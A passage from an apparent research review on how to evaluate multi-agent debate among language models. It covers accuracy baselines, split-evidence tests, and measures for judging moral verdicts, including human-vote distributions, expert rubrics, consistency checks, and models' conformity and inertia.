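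When all three answers differed, debate corrected more answers than it made wrong with both models. Hu and colleagues conclude that strong disagreement shows where debate is safe, but it was safe here mainly because the vote had so few right answers to lose. Ministral's vote was right on only about 18 of these 93 questions, and debate made half of those answers wrong.

Disagreement among the votes was a poor predictor of where debate helped. Of Llama's 47 corrections, 17 came when all three votes agreed and 14 when only two did. (The paper's abstract describes all 31 as unanimous.) An evaluator who tested only questions with three different answers would have missed these 31 corrections, along with 35 of the 37 losses.

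Debating only when all three votes differed scored 45.0% for Llama and 50.7% for Ministral, 1.3 and 1.7 points better than the best single procedure. Neither difference is distinguishable from zero. Hu and colleagues also tried to find the mistakes on which all three votes agreed by asking Llama for one reason its answer might be wrong and whether it would change that answer. Llama changed its answer in all 127 cases, including the 66 where it had been right.

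### Recovery without any debate

Choosing questions because the agents first got them wrong is a more serious mistake. Unusually bad results tend to be followed by more typical ones (regression to the mean), so scores on these questions would tend to rise even without debate.

If a model has a 90% chance of being right on each of 500 easier questions and a 30% chance on each of 500 harder ones, its first answers will be wrong, on average, on 50 of the easier questions and 350 of the harder ones. If it answers those 400 again with no new information, it will on average get 45 of the easier ones and 105 of the harder ones right. An evaluator who looked only at first-round errors would report that the model had corrected 37.5% of them.

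But on a second attempt, the model would also miss 150 of the 600 questions it first got right, so its overall accuracy would be 60% both times.

To avoid this, evaluators can use one set of answers to choose the questions, then draw fresh first answers for the experiment. Alternatively, they can keep the original answers and compare debate with a no-peer control on the same questions.

### When every agent has the same information

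In most debate benchmarks, all the agents read the same question. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that such agents can't add information for one another. Let $Y$ be the right answer, $X_{\text{shared}}$ the text that everyone sees, $X_i$ the evidence that only agent $i$ sees, and $H$ the transcript of the debate. $I$ stands for mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Then

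$$I(Y; X_1, \ldots, X_K \mid X_{\text{shared}}) = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; I(Y; H \mid X_{\text{shared}}) = 0.$$

If the agents' private evidence adds no information about the right answer beyond the shared text, the debate transcript adds none either, because the agents produce it from what they have read plus randomness unrelated to the answer. A perfect reasoner who had the question would therefore gain nothing from reading the debate.

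Because language models aren't perfect reasoners, a message can be very useful to them even if it adds no information in this sense. One example is the task of finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051. The answer, 83 and 97, follows from the question, but finding it takes a long search, while checking it takes one multiplication. Debate between identically informed agents has its best chance on problems like this, where a right answer is easier to recognise than to find. The proposition doesn't show whether debate is better than using the same computation for more samples.

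Different models may also know different facts from training. They are then not identically informed, even if they receive the same prompt.

The logic puzzles of Wu and colleagues, published in November 2025, give agents with limited reasoning ability a good chance to help one another. Each of the 1,800 puzzles has four to nine characters, and an agent has to identify the truth-tellers, the liars and the spies, who may lie or tell the truth. The agent can check a proposed solution against the characters' statements one at a time. Guessing rarely works, because a four-character puzzle with exactly one spy has 32 possible solutions.

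These puzzles are also useful because the system votes on each character separately, so the group can reach a complete solution that no single agent had. If three agents are each wrong about a different character, the other two agents outvote each mistake.

Wu and colleagues also found that larger teams and teams whose first answers were more accurate finished with higher accuracy. After accounting for those differences, starting without a clear majority was associated with a further gain of 8.5 points in the share of roles identified correctly. A second pass through the puzzle and showing agents each other's confidence made no clear difference.

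However, the large gains reported earlier are measured from a low baseline. On the eight-character puzzles, the average agent initially solved 22.7% and the majority vote only 3.3%. Most of the teams mixed strong and weak models, and the weak ones may have outvoted the strong one. If the two weaker agents solved almost nothing, the strongest would have solved more than 60% alone, compared with the 36.0% that the team reached after debate. The averages can't show whether this happened, so the study needed to compare each team with its best member.

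### Giving each agent different evidence

When each agent holds facts that the others lack, the facts may be useful only in combination. Suppose each of three agents holds a 0 or a 1, chosen at random, and the question is whether the total is odd. An agent must know all three numbers to do better than chance.

Social psychologists have a standard test of this kind, the hidden profile, which Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced in 1985. A group chooses between candidates. The facts that everyone sees favour one candidate, but the facts scattered among the members make another the better choice. Human groups often mostly discuss what they all know and miss the better candidate.

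Sajjadi Mohammadabadi built a version for five agents. Four candidates have scores from 1 to 5 on ten criteria. Every agent sees the same four criteria, which favour a decoy, and two of the other six, which favour the right candidate. These scores fit the design:

| | Four shared criteria | One agent's two private criteria | That agent's total | All ten criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy | 20 | 4 | 24 | 32 |
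| Right candidate | 8 | 10 | 18 | 38 |

The right candidate is six points ahead overall, but the decoy is six points ahead on the criteria each agent has. An agent needs at least five of the six private criteria to put the right candidate in the lead. It starts with two, so it has to get three more from its peers.

The agents were copies of Llama 3.1 8B, and the test had 200 items:

| Condition | Accuracy |
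|---|---|
| Vote among the five agents, no exchange | 7.7% |
| Debate | 18.2% |
| Placebo messages from other items | 24.8% |
| Guessing | 25.0% |
| One model with all the evidence | 92.5% |

The vote does worse than guessing because the evidence leads each agent to the decoy. Anything that disrupts the agents' answers will therefore raise the score, even if it gives them no information. Debate appears to gain more than ten points over the vote, but that comparison alone can't show that debate helped. The placebo raised the score more than debate did, although it also used 48% more tokens.

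The transcripts suggest that debate mostly reinforced the agents' shared mistake. All the agents mentioned all their private criteria on only 6% of items. In separate exploratory logs, an agent whose four peers also named the decoy abandoned it 4.4% of the time in debate and 63.0% of the time after placebo messages.

This is strong evidence that these agents failed to exchange and combine what they knew, since the same model could nearly always solve the task with all the evidence in one prompt. The test also had plenty of room to reveal a gain. The result doesn't show that split evidence is useless for debate, or that larger models would fail in the same way. The experiment covers only one small model, one debate procedure and an artificial task. A prompt that made every agent list its private scores might have done much better.

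Private reasoning may be another obstacle. In a follow-up on 50 items, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 14B scored 100% when it had all the evidence and 0% in debate. About 94% of its text was private thinking that the other agents never saw.

### What each kind of benchmark can reveal

| Type of benchmark | What it can reveal | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Exams near the ceiling, such as GPQA Diamond with the strongest models | Harm from debate | Too few errors left to detect a gain; some may be errors in the key |
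| The same exams with older or smaller models | Corrective and harmful changes in large numbers | Results may not carry over to stronger models |
| Harder exams, such as Humanity's Last Exam | Whether the strongest models correct one another | Often no agent has the right answer; tools may do the work |
| Questions that combine several passages, such as MuSiQue | Whether debate helps agents use evidence they all have | Debates may write far more than votes |
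| Newly generated logic puzzles | Gains where answers are easier to check than to find | One strong agent may supply the solution |
| Yes-or-no error detection, such as ReaLMistake | Whether different models catch different mistakes | Guesses and a tendency to flag everything can look like skill |
| Split evidence | Whether agents pass on and combine facts | A vote below chance makes any disruption look like a gain |

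## What makes one answer to an ethical question better than another?

Because the Disneyland dilemma has no answer key, an evaluator has to decide what makes one verdict better than another. Some researchers compare the verdicts with people's verdicts, some grade the reasoning, and some check whether an agent judges similar cases the same way. A debate can do well by one of these standards and badly by another, so evaluators should choose a standard before they see the results.

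### The verdict most people gave

*Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) contains 32,766 stories from the Reddit forum that Sachdeva and van Nuenen later used, along with 626,714 verdicts from people who replied. Each story's label is whichever of the forum's five verdicts got the most votes. In one story, the writer shuts the door on a salesperson before he can start his pitch. All seven verdicts were against the salesperson, so the label is "other", meaning that the other party was in the wrong.

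An evaluator can treat these labels as an answer key and count corrective and harmful changes as before. But a popular verdict may be wrong. The voters are people who chose to comment, and they usually have only the writer's side of the story. Lourie and colleagues present their data as a description of what one community thinks and warn that that community's norms may not suit another.

The label also doesn't show how divided the voters were, since votes of 7 to 0 and 4 to 3 produce the same label. In a sample of the stories, voters blamed the other party in 54.4% of individual verdicts, so an agent that always sided with the writer would agree with more than half of them without reading the stories. If debate merely makes agents more lenient toward the writer, that alone may raise its score.

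### The whole spread of verdicts

A second approach compares the agents' verdicts with the reference distribution. Let $P(v)$ be the share of people who gave verdict $v$, and $Q(v)$ the share of agents who did. The total variation distance between them is

$$d(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_v |P(v) - Q(v)|.$$

It is 0 when the two spreads are identical and 1 when they have no verdict in common. With only two verdicts, it equals the difference between the two spreads in the share that chose a given verdict.

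Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, measured this distance on 1,618 dilemmas from the same forum, with an average of 32 human verdicts each. They kept only verdicts that cleared or blamed the writer. They also had a model reword every post and dropped those it still identified as coming from the forum, which lowers the chance that a tested model had memorised the replies. Each tested model then judged each dilemma as many times as people had.

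The GPT models came closest of the single models, with an average distance of 0.25. A panel that mixed several models came closer, at 0.22. On the dilemmas that divided opinion most, the distance grew to about 0.34 for the GPT models and 0.3 for the panel.

Part of that growth is arithmetic. A model that always gives the majority verdict has a distance of 0.05 when people split 95 to 5, and 0.5 when they split evenly. On an evenly split dilemma, a distance of 0.34 means the model gave one verdict about 84% of the time. The models mostly gave one verdict per dilemma, whether or not people were divided.

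But it isn't obvious that agents should copy human disagreement, because some of it is error. Suppose that 40% of commenters blame the writer only because they misread the post. To reach a distance of 0, 40% of the agents would have to make the same mistake. A debate that cleared up the misreading would move the agents away from the reference distribution and so lower their score.

Agents can also match a distribution more closely without reasoning any better. Russo and colleagues improved the match by 64.3% without any exchange between agents, using a prompt that listed values sampled from the ones people had cited on similar topics. Evaluators should credit debate with a gain on this measure only if it beats a prompt of that kind.

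### One debate, opposite scores

Suppose 60% of people say the writer of a post did nothing wrong and 40% say the writer did something wrong. Ten agents start with the same split, six to four. After they debate, all ten say the writer did nothing wrong. The table adds a third case, in which all ten end up blaming the writer.

| Agents' verdicts | Match with the majority verdict | Match with one person picked at random | Total variation distance |
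|---|---|---|---|
| 6 clear, 4 blame (before debate) | 60% | 52% | 0 |
| 10 clear (after debate) | 100% | 60% | 0.4 |
| 10 blame (after debate) | 0% | 40% | 0.6 |

The distance after the first debate is half of $|0.6 - 1| + |0.4 - 0|$, or 0.4. So the debate that clears the writer gains 40 points on one measure but falls from a perfect score to a poor one on another. This is a gain if the agents are meant to find the forum's verdict, but a loss if they are meant to show a user how opinion divides.

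Scoring agents against individual people also rewards unanimity. Before the debate, an agent and a randomly chosen person agree with probability $0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.52$. After it, the probability is 0.6, because agents that always give the more common verdict match people more often than agents that give each verdict as often as people do.

As in the earlier two-question example, a vote on the first verdicts would have produced the same 40-point gain. But a system that outputs one verdict is always at least 0.4 from this distribution. To use the distance, an evaluator has to record each agent's verdict or ask the system to estimate how people would split.

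Lourie and colleagues suggest cross-entropy, $-\sum_v P(v)\ln Q(v)$, as an alternative to total variation distance. Lower values are better. Here it rises from 0.67 before the debate to infinity afterwards, because the agents then give no weight to a verdict that 40% of people chose. Total variation distance stays finite, so it is easier to use when agents often end up unanimous.

### The limit that human disagreement sets

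When people split 60–40 on a dilemma, no single verdict can agree with more than 60% of them. An agent that scores 60% against individual votes on such dilemmas has therefore reached the maximum score, and an evaluator who compares it with 100% will overestimate its room for improvement by 40 points.

Lourie and colleagues estimated this limit for their whole collection. They imagined an oracle that knows, for every story, the probability $p_{ij}$ that a random member of the community gives verdict $j$ to story $i$, but not how the actual voters voted. Nobody can observe those probabilities directly, so they treated the votes as a sample:

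$$p_i \sim \text{Dirichlet}(\alpha), \qquad Y_i \sim \text{Multinomial}(p_i, N_i),$$

where $Y_i$ holds the vote counts for story $i$ and $N_i$ is the number of voters. They fitted $\alpha$ to all the votes and then calculated the oracle's score, averaged over the probabilities that each story's votes make plausible. In three simulations where they knew the true answer, the estimate was off by at most 3.1%.

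The score was F1, averaged over the five verdicts so that rare ones count as much as common ones. The oracle scored 0.707, humans 0.490, and the best of the 2020 models 0.305. The human score looks low because one person's opinion is a poor predictor of a divided crowd. The oracle's score is therefore a better target, and debate's room for improvement should be measured against it.

Small numbers of votes add noise to both standards. The median story in *Scruples* has eight verdicts. If the true split is 60 to 40 and eight people vote independently, the minority view wins 17% of the time and ties 23% of the time. Agents that reproduced the true split exactly would still be at an average distance of 0.14 from the eight votes. With 32 human verdicts and 32 from a model, both drawn from the same 60–40 split, the average distance is about 0.10, so roughly 0.10 is a better baseline than zero for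 the panel's distance of 0.22.

The agents are also a small sample. If five agents each have a 0.6 probability of clearing the writer, the share that do will differ from 0.6 by an average of 0.17 by chance. An evaluator who cares about the distribution has to run each debate many times and pool the verdicts.

### Expert rubrics

Verdicts reveal little about how an agent reached them. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) object that most tests have models predict verdicts on tidy scenarios with the moral features already highlighted. They would rather assess whether a model finds the relevant features, weighs them, connects them to moral reasons, reaches a coherent judgement and notices when information is missing.

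*MoReBench* (2025) does something similar on a large scale. Fifty-three people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for its 1,000 scenarios, and a second expert reviewed each rubric. The criteria cover identifying considerations, reasoning clearly, weighing considerations against each other, giving useful advice and avoiding harmful advice. Each criterion has a weight from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically detrimental). An answer gets full marks if it meets every positive criterion and no negative one.

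An invented rubric for the Disneyland dilemma shows how debate could help. Suppose it gives +3 for discussing what the savings are for, +2 for asking whether the ultimatum is fair, and −1 for belittling the girlfriend, with avoiding the −1 item counting as a point earned. An answer that discusses the savings (3 points) and doesn't belittle the girlfriend (1 point) but ignores the ultimatum earns 4 of the 6 available points, or 67%. If another agent then points out the ultimatum and the first agent discusses whether it is fair, the score rises to 100%, even if the verdict stays the same.

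A rubric might favour one verdict, so *MoReBench* tested for this by having two groups of experts write good essays for opposite conclusions on 30 cases. The average scores were 0.53 and 0.55, with no significant difference. Thirty cases are too few to rule out a modest bias, but the result is encouraging. Even good expert essays fell well short of full marks, so this measure has a ceiling somewhere below 1.

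Longer answers have more chances to meet criteria, and debate tends to produce long answers. In three of the five model families that *MoReBench* tested, the smallest model scored highest, probably because it wrote down more of its reasoning. The benchmark's length correction multiplies the score by 1,000 and divides by the average number of characters. This is crude because a model that scores 40 with 500 characters ends up with 80, ahead of one that scores 70 with 1,000. Giving the debated answer and the solo answer the same length limit would be a cleaner way to control for length.

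The most damaging criticism is about the criteria themselves. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that many criteria require particular wording or combine several requirements, contrary to the benchmark's own instructions. They had GPT-5.4 find criteria that were too specific and propose new versions, which Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed. This process changed 44% of the 11,450 criteria for the 500 public scenarios. The average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3, and every model gained between 16.8 and 20.8 points.

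Rewording a rubric can add 18 points without any model getting better at ethics, so a debate that teaches agents to phrase things the way the experts did could add points too. The rewritten rubric also barely separates Gemma 3 4B, a small model that scores 89.0, from GPT-5.4, which scores 89.9. With so small a gap between those two, it will probably be hard to detect what a debate adds.

Experts' rubrics also leave things out, so an agent that raises a good point in a debate may get no credit for it. When Zhu and Lazar asked models to write their own rubrics, three leading models covered 84% to 89% of the content of the human rubrics, compared with 68% to 72% in their ordinary answers. On 100 cases, 11 models' rubrics contained 5,748 points that the human rubrics lacked, and the human rubrics contained 2,542 that the models' lacked. Nearly half of the models' extra points were about practical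 wisdom or framing, such as giving actionable steps, and some philosophers wouldn't count those as moral considerations. The two sides were about even on consequences.

### How many relevant considerations the answer keeps

An evaluator can list the facts that matter to a case and check whether they still appear after the debate, instead of grading the whole argument. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Deliberative Illusion* with 710 stories from *Scruples* on which people disagreed. GPT-5 broke each story into short factual statements and marked those whose omission could change the judgement. Each agent got some of the facts and a starting position. After every round, a model checked which facts still appeared in the agents' messages.

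Before the debate, the agents together mentioned all the critical facts. After three rounds, between 22% and 65% of those facts had disappeared from every agent's message, depending on the model and on which agents could read each other's messages. Agents also drop facts when they work alone, but fewer. In a companion test on news stories, GPT-4.1 lost 19.2% of critical facts over three rounds when agents exchanged no messages and 67.8% with full exchange.

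Dropping a fact during a debate doesn't always make the answer worse. An agent may have taken the fact into account in round one and not repeated it, and a good summary leaves things out on purpose. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet separate useful compression from harmful omission. Deciding which facts are critical is also a moral judgement, and people disagree about it. The study's three annotators had an agreement score of only 0.541 on that question, compared with 0.947 on which side an agent had taken.

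Coverage can be about values as well as facts. Russo and colleagues sorted the reasons that people and models gave into 60 values. The ten most common made up 81.6% of the models' mentions and 35.2% of the people's. Autonomy accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of the people's. A debate among such models may repeat autonomy from several angles and miss values that a human reader would have raised. But listing more values doesn't necessarily make an argument better, and this measure doesn't capture how well the values are weighed.

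### The same verdict when only irrelevant details change

If an agent blames the writer in one version of a story and clears them in a reworded version, at least one of the two answers has a bad explanation. An evaluator can spot this without knowing which verdict is right.

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, built a test on this idea. In one of its three scenarios, an agent monitoring an industrial site detects a chemical leak. Its instructions say to wait for approval, but an engineer asks it to step in at once. The researchers wrote five versions with the same facts in different words, and raised the stakes in five steps, from a contained leak to the poisoning of a wildlife reserve and a nearby school. They then checked four properties:

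- stability, meaning that rewording doesn't change how often the agent steps in
- monotonicity, meaning that as the harm grows, the rate moves in one direction or stays put
- decisiveness, meaning that repeated runs don't split close to half and half
- Pareto viability, meaning that the agent avoids an option when everyone affected prefers another one and every authority permits it

The researchers ran each combination of wording and stakes 100 times. Chance alone would move a 50% rate by about 5 points between batches of that size, so they subtracted this noise before calling a model unstable. None of the nine leading models passed in all three scenarios. With the level of harm held fixed, rewording changed the rate by as much as 99 points.

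*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) reports a milder effect on a different test, in which irrelevant noise changed how many moral features eight models listed but not the moral content of the lists. Naming the relevant features may be easier to do consistently than choosing an action when two duties conflict.

An agent can be consistent without having good ethical judgment. One that always steps in is stable, monotonic and decisive, and it fails only the Pareto test, in the versions where the added facts make stepping in pointless. Someone also has to decide which details should not affect the answer. Rewording clearly shouldn't, but whether the answer to the Disneyland dilemma should be different for a friend than for a girlfriend is itself an ethical question.

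Decisiveness also conflicts with matching a distribution. An agent that clears the writer in 60% of runs reproduces the 60–40 split, but its verdict is almost as random as a coin toss. Ten agents can meet both standards if six always clear the writer and four never do. Evaluators should therefore measure consistency within each agent and disagreement between agents separately.

### What three views of ethics would accept

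The choice between these standards depends partly on what makes a moral claim true, which philosophers dispute.

Moral realists, such as Russ Shafer-Landau in *Moral Realism* (2003), hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. On this view, 60% of the forum can be wrong, just as 60% of a class can get a sum wrong. The vote is evidence only to the extent that people judge such cases well. A realist would give more weight to agents dropping a false belief about the case, correcting a bad inference, or reaching the same verdict by separate lines of reasoning.

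Constructivists think moral truths depend on what people would accept under the right conditions. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon argues that an act is wrong if principles that no one could reasonably reject would forbid it. This view gives discussion a bigger role than realism does, because hearing every affected person's objections is part of finding the answer. But agreement between three copies of a language model doesn't necessarily count, because they can't accept anything on behalf of the boyfriend and the girlfriend, who each have their own complaints. A constructivist would look for a debate that brought out both complaints and answered them.

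For a relativist, a moral claim is true or false only relative to some group's standards or agreement, a view Gilbert Harman set out in "Moral Relativism Defended" (1975). Human verdicts then become much better evidence, provided they come from that group. But members of a group can misapply their own standards or get the facts wrong, so a relativist can still say that a majority made a mistake.

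| Measure | Realist | Constructivist | Relativist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority verdict | Useful if people judge such cases well | Weak, since a quick vote isn't informed agreement | Good evidence for the group that voted |
| Reference distribution | Little value as a target | Shows whose objections still need an answer | Good evidence of how far the group shares a standard |
| Expert rubric | Useful if the experts see the reasons clearly | Useful if the criteria include everyone affected | Useful if the experts share the group's standards |
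| Coverage of considerations | Needed | Needed | Needed, with the group deciding what is relevant |
| Consistency | Needed | Needed | Needed |

Consistency, coverage and getting the facts of the case right make an answer better on all three views. On each view, an answer is worse if its verdict changes when someone rewords the story, or if its argument overlooks the ultimatum in the Disneyland dilemma. The Pareto test is also fairly defensible on all three, though a realist could object that everyone affected might want something wrong.

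These measures are better at exposing bad answers than at ranking good ones. Two agents can know all the facts, cover every consideration, stay consistent and still disagree about the trip to Florida. An evaluator can then pick a moral theory or a community and report the result as relative to it. *MoReBench* has a companion set of 150 scenarios that test whether a model can reason within a named theory. Models averaged 65.9% on Kantian ethics, which centres on duties, and 58.0% on Aristotle's ethics of character. These scores measure how well a model applies a theory, which people can agree on even if they reject the theory.

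### Swapping the standard in the middle of a study

Giovannelli and Kent (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, built a debate system in which the standard for judging answers is an adjustable setting. They argue that debate is most valuable on defeasible questions, where better reasoning could in principle overturn any position. In their main test, two o4-mini agents, one arguing as an empiricist and the other as a believer in the supernatural, debated whether free will exists. The agents held ten five-round debates per setting.

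The agents challenged each other's claims and replied. An adjudicator, also o4-mini, gave each challenge and each reply a logic score $s_L$ and an ethics score $s_E$, and combined them as

$$s = w_L s_L + w_E s_E, \qquad w_L + w_E = 1.$$

The higher total won if the two were far enough apart. Otherwise, the dispute stayed unresolved. In one exchange, the empiricist objected that the other agent had no replicable evidence for a non-physical soul. The adjudicator scored the challenge 0.8 for logic and the reply 0.3, so the challenge won.

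| Setting | Challenge upheld | Reply upheld | Unresolved | Debates won by the empiricist | Debates won by the supernaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic only | 58.6% | 33.5% | 7.8% | 8 | 2 |
| Equal weights | 63.7% | 24.5% | 11.8% | 10 | 0 |
| Ethics only | 13.5% | 13.3% | 73.2% | 2 | 9 |

(The last row has eleven wins in ten debates, presumably because of a tie.)

Giovannelli and Kent attribute the 73.2% to both agents' preference for arguing logical points, which left an ethics-only adjudicator with nothing to judge in most disputes. On this explanation, the figure doesn't prove that ethical disputes can't be settled. The topic supports their explanation, since whether free will exists is mainly a question of metaphysics. Agents arguing over the Disneyland dilemma would surely raise more ethical points, but nobody has run this comparison on that dilemma.

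The change of winner is more interesting, but it depends on few decisions. With ethics only, the adjudicator settled about 13 of the roughly 49 disputes in each debate. It also applied a single duty-based theory, which suited the supernaturalist's argument that moral responsibility requires free will. The adjudicator might have picked a different winner if it had applied a utilitarian theory.

The graded arguments also differed across the three settings. In each new round, agents had to weaken claims the adjudicator had ruled against, so the debates diverged. Scoring one fixed set of transcripts under all three settings would show how much of the reversal comes from the standard itself.

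## What does debate change when there is no answer key?

An evaluator who can't grade the final verdict can still measure how the agents reached it. Between them, four experiments tracked how often verdicts changed and in which direction, which facts dropped out of the discussion, and whether agents that said they agreed also changed their answers.

### How often verdicts change

Sachdeva and van Nuenen chose their 1,000 dilemmas from 3,272 forum posts from early 2025, which were probably too recent to be in the models' training data. They had pairs of different models debate each dilemma in parallel, and told the models in the prompt that finding the correct verdict mattered more than agreeing.

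| Pair | Changed its first verdict | No agreement after four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 | Claude 28.2%, GPT 3.1% | 9.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% | 17.4% |

These are shares of all 1,000 dilemmas. Many debates ended immediately because the two models agreed from the start, so the rates on disputed dilemmas are two to three times as high.

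GPT-4.1 rarely changed its verdicts, so the final verdicts in its debates mostly resembled its first ones. It initially cleared the writer on 79% to 85% of dilemmas, compared with about 55% for Claude and 51% for Gemini. Groups that included GPT-4.1 ended up more lenient towards writers than Claude or Gemini had been, perhaps only because the most lenient agent was also the least likely to change its verdict.

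Changing verdicts often isn't a sign of open-mindedness either. Llama 3.1 8B changed its verdict more than any other model, in up to 45% of cases, yet its debates failed to reach agreement 28% to 31% of the time, compared with 8% to 15% for the larger Llama 3.1 70B.

The set-up affected verdicts even before the agents read each other's messages. Gemini cleared the writer in about half of its first-round verdicts, but in only 27% when it judged the same posts alone. The main difference was that the first-round prompt announced a debate. Gemini's first-round and solo verdicts matched on 54% of dilemmas, compared with about 86% for GPT. An evaluator who used Gemini's solo verdicts as the baseline would attribute to the debate a shift that the prompt had already produced.

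### Who speaks first

In sequential debates between Claude and GPT, the two models agreed within one round nearly 90% of the time when Claude spoke first, but only 40% of the time when GPT spoke first.

In the parallel debates, GPT and Claude agreed on 66.1% of dilemmas before either had seen the other's verdict. When GPT spoke second and had read Claude's verdict, it agreed much more often than that, even though it almost never changed its verdict in parallel debates. Claude agreed with GPT less often when it spoke second. The two formats use slightly different prompts, which may explain some of these differences. Gemini, like GPT, usually agreed when it spoke second, siding with either partner about 90% of the time.

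With three agents, the effects depended on the full speaking order. When GPT spoke first and Claude spoke last, GPT steered more than 70% of dilemmas towards clearing the writer. This effect disappeared when Claude moved up to second.

### Inertia and conformity

Sachdeva and van Nuenen used a statistical model to separate an agent's tendency to repeat itself (inertia) from its tendency to follow others (conformity). For model $m$ judging dilemma $d$, each possible verdict $v$ gets a score:

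$$s_v = \theta_{mv} + \phi_{dv} + \alpha_m \mathbf{1}[v = v_{m,r-1}] + \gamma_{\text{prev},m}\, n_v^{\text{prev}} + \gamma_{\text{within},m}\, n_v^{\text{within}}$$

The terms are:

- $\theta_{mv}$, the model's general preference for that verdict, such as GPT's for clearing the writer
- $\phi_{dv}$, how strongly the dilemma itself favours the verdict, whichever model is judging
- $\alpha_m$, the inertia, which counts only if the model gave this verdict in the previous round
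- $\gamma_{\text{prev},m}$, the pull of each vote for the verdict in previous rounds
- $\gamma_{\text{within},m}$, the pull of each vote from agents that have already spoken in this round

The probability of verdict $v$ is $e^{s_v}$ divided by the sum of $e^{s}$ over all five verdicts. Raising $e$ to the power of an influence's coefficient gives an odds ratio, the factor by which that influence multiplies the odds of a verdict. A ratio of 1 means the influence has no effect.

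| Model | Own verdict in the last round | Each vote in previous rounds | Each vote earlier in this round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.31 | 1.30 | 9.20 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.39 | 1.47 | 1.03 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.76 | 0.99 | 5.21 |

Suppose a model would otherwise be equally likely to clear or blame the writer. It cleared the writer in the last round, and one other agent has just blamed the writer in this one. Ignoring other votes from previous rounds, GPT's odds of switching are 9.20 to 8.31, or 53%. Gemini would switch 65% of the time and Claude 19%. If nobody had spoken before GPT in this round, its chance of switching would be 11%. The same model can therefore look stubborn or compliant depending on whether it hears other agents before answering in each round.

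The inertia term probably measures more than stubbornness, because the equation has no term for a model's settled view of a particular dilemma. If Claude would blame the girlfriend every time it read the Disneyland post, it would repeat that verdict in each round, and the equation would count the repetition as inertia. The size of the coefficients also depends on the form of the equation. A version in which inertia and conformity could reinforce each other fitted the data better and cut Claude's inertia coefficient from 1.51 to 0.87. The models stayed in the same order, so their ranking is more reliable than the coefficients themselves.

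Qian found a possible reason why models stick to their answers. When the prompt contained only the question, Qwen3.8-27B gave an average probability of 45.9% to the option it went on to choose. When the prompt also contained its own answer, the average was 93.0%. For another model, Inkling, the average rose from 77.7% to 98.7%. The later prompt also contained the other agent's messages, so the increases can't be attributed to the model's own answer alone. But the comparison suggests that having its own answer in the prompt makes a model much more likely to give it again.

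### Groups that accept more harm

In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) tested whether group discussion shifts moral judgements in a consistent direction. They had six models rate how acceptable it is to harm someone for the greater good, such as pushing one person to their death to save five, from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). A solo agent gave one rating. In the group condition, two or three copies of a model discussed the dilemma for six rounds, and then each gave a final rating that the others couldn't see.

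The groups gave higher, more utilitarian ratings, meaning they put more weight on the total benefit and less on the rule against harm. Ratings shifted in personal dilemmas, where someone inflicts the harm directly, but did not clearly change in impersonal ones, such as flipping a switch that kills one person and saves several. The table shows how much group discussion multiplied the odds of a higher rating.

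| Model | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.2 |
| QwQ | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 2.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8 (clear only in groups of three) |

These ratios may sound more dramatic than the underlying ratings. Working alone on the personal dilemmas, GPT-4.1 gave an average rating of 2.66, and QwQ, the most utilitarian of the six models, gave 3.56. Both averages are below the neutral midpoint of 4, so a group could give higher ratings than its members did alone and still disapprove.

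Human groups show a similar shift. Rokosz and colleagues (2025) traced it to greater sensitivity to consequences, with no loss of respect for moral rules. Keshmirian and colleagues conclude that language models shift for other reasons, which vary from model to model. The evidence for this conclusion is shaky. They write that groups became more impartial between strangers and people close to them, but their results by model show impartiality falling in five of the six models, and willingness to cause harm rising in five of the six. Either some of the signs are reversed or the summary is wrong. Some groups also became less utilitarian on a separate set of dilemmas about acting and failing to act, so the shift doesn't extend to every kind of moral question.

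The main weakness is the comparison between group and solo agents. Agents in groups were asked to reach a consensus and wrote six messages each before their final rating, while the solo agent answered once. No control had an agent reconsider the dilemma six times alone.

One published discussion suggests why that matters. A parent in occupied territory must hand over one of two children to be killed, or lose both. The ratings for making that choice went up as follows:

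| | Six rounds of discussion | Private rating afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 2, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6 | 7 |
| Second agent | 3, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6 | 6 |

The agents make most of their arguments in the first four messages. After that, they largely repeat them in warmer language, and the ratings keep rising. Perhaps each agent was responding to the other's score, but a single agent might also have raised its rating after rereading its own arguments. The private ratings don't show which explanation is right, because each agent still has the whole discussion in its prompt when it gives one.

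Agents can also drift towards the answer their model would have given without a debate. Wan and colleagues assigned each agent a starting position, but after the debate the majority's answer matched the model's direct answer on 66% to 76% of the forum stories. Some of the apparent persuasion is therefore probably agents dropping their assigned positions.

### Facts that disappear from the messages

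Wan and colleagues tracked facts in 1,044 news articles as well as in the 710 forum stories described earlier. They connected the agents in one of three ways: all to all, in a chain where each read only its neighbours, or in a branching tree. After three rounds, these shares of the critical facts no longer appeared in any agent's message:

| Model | Forum stories | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 53.5–64.7% | 67.8–72.7% |
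| Gemini 3 Flash | 22.5–23.3% | 35.1–38.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 21.7–22.8% | 28.3–29.6% |

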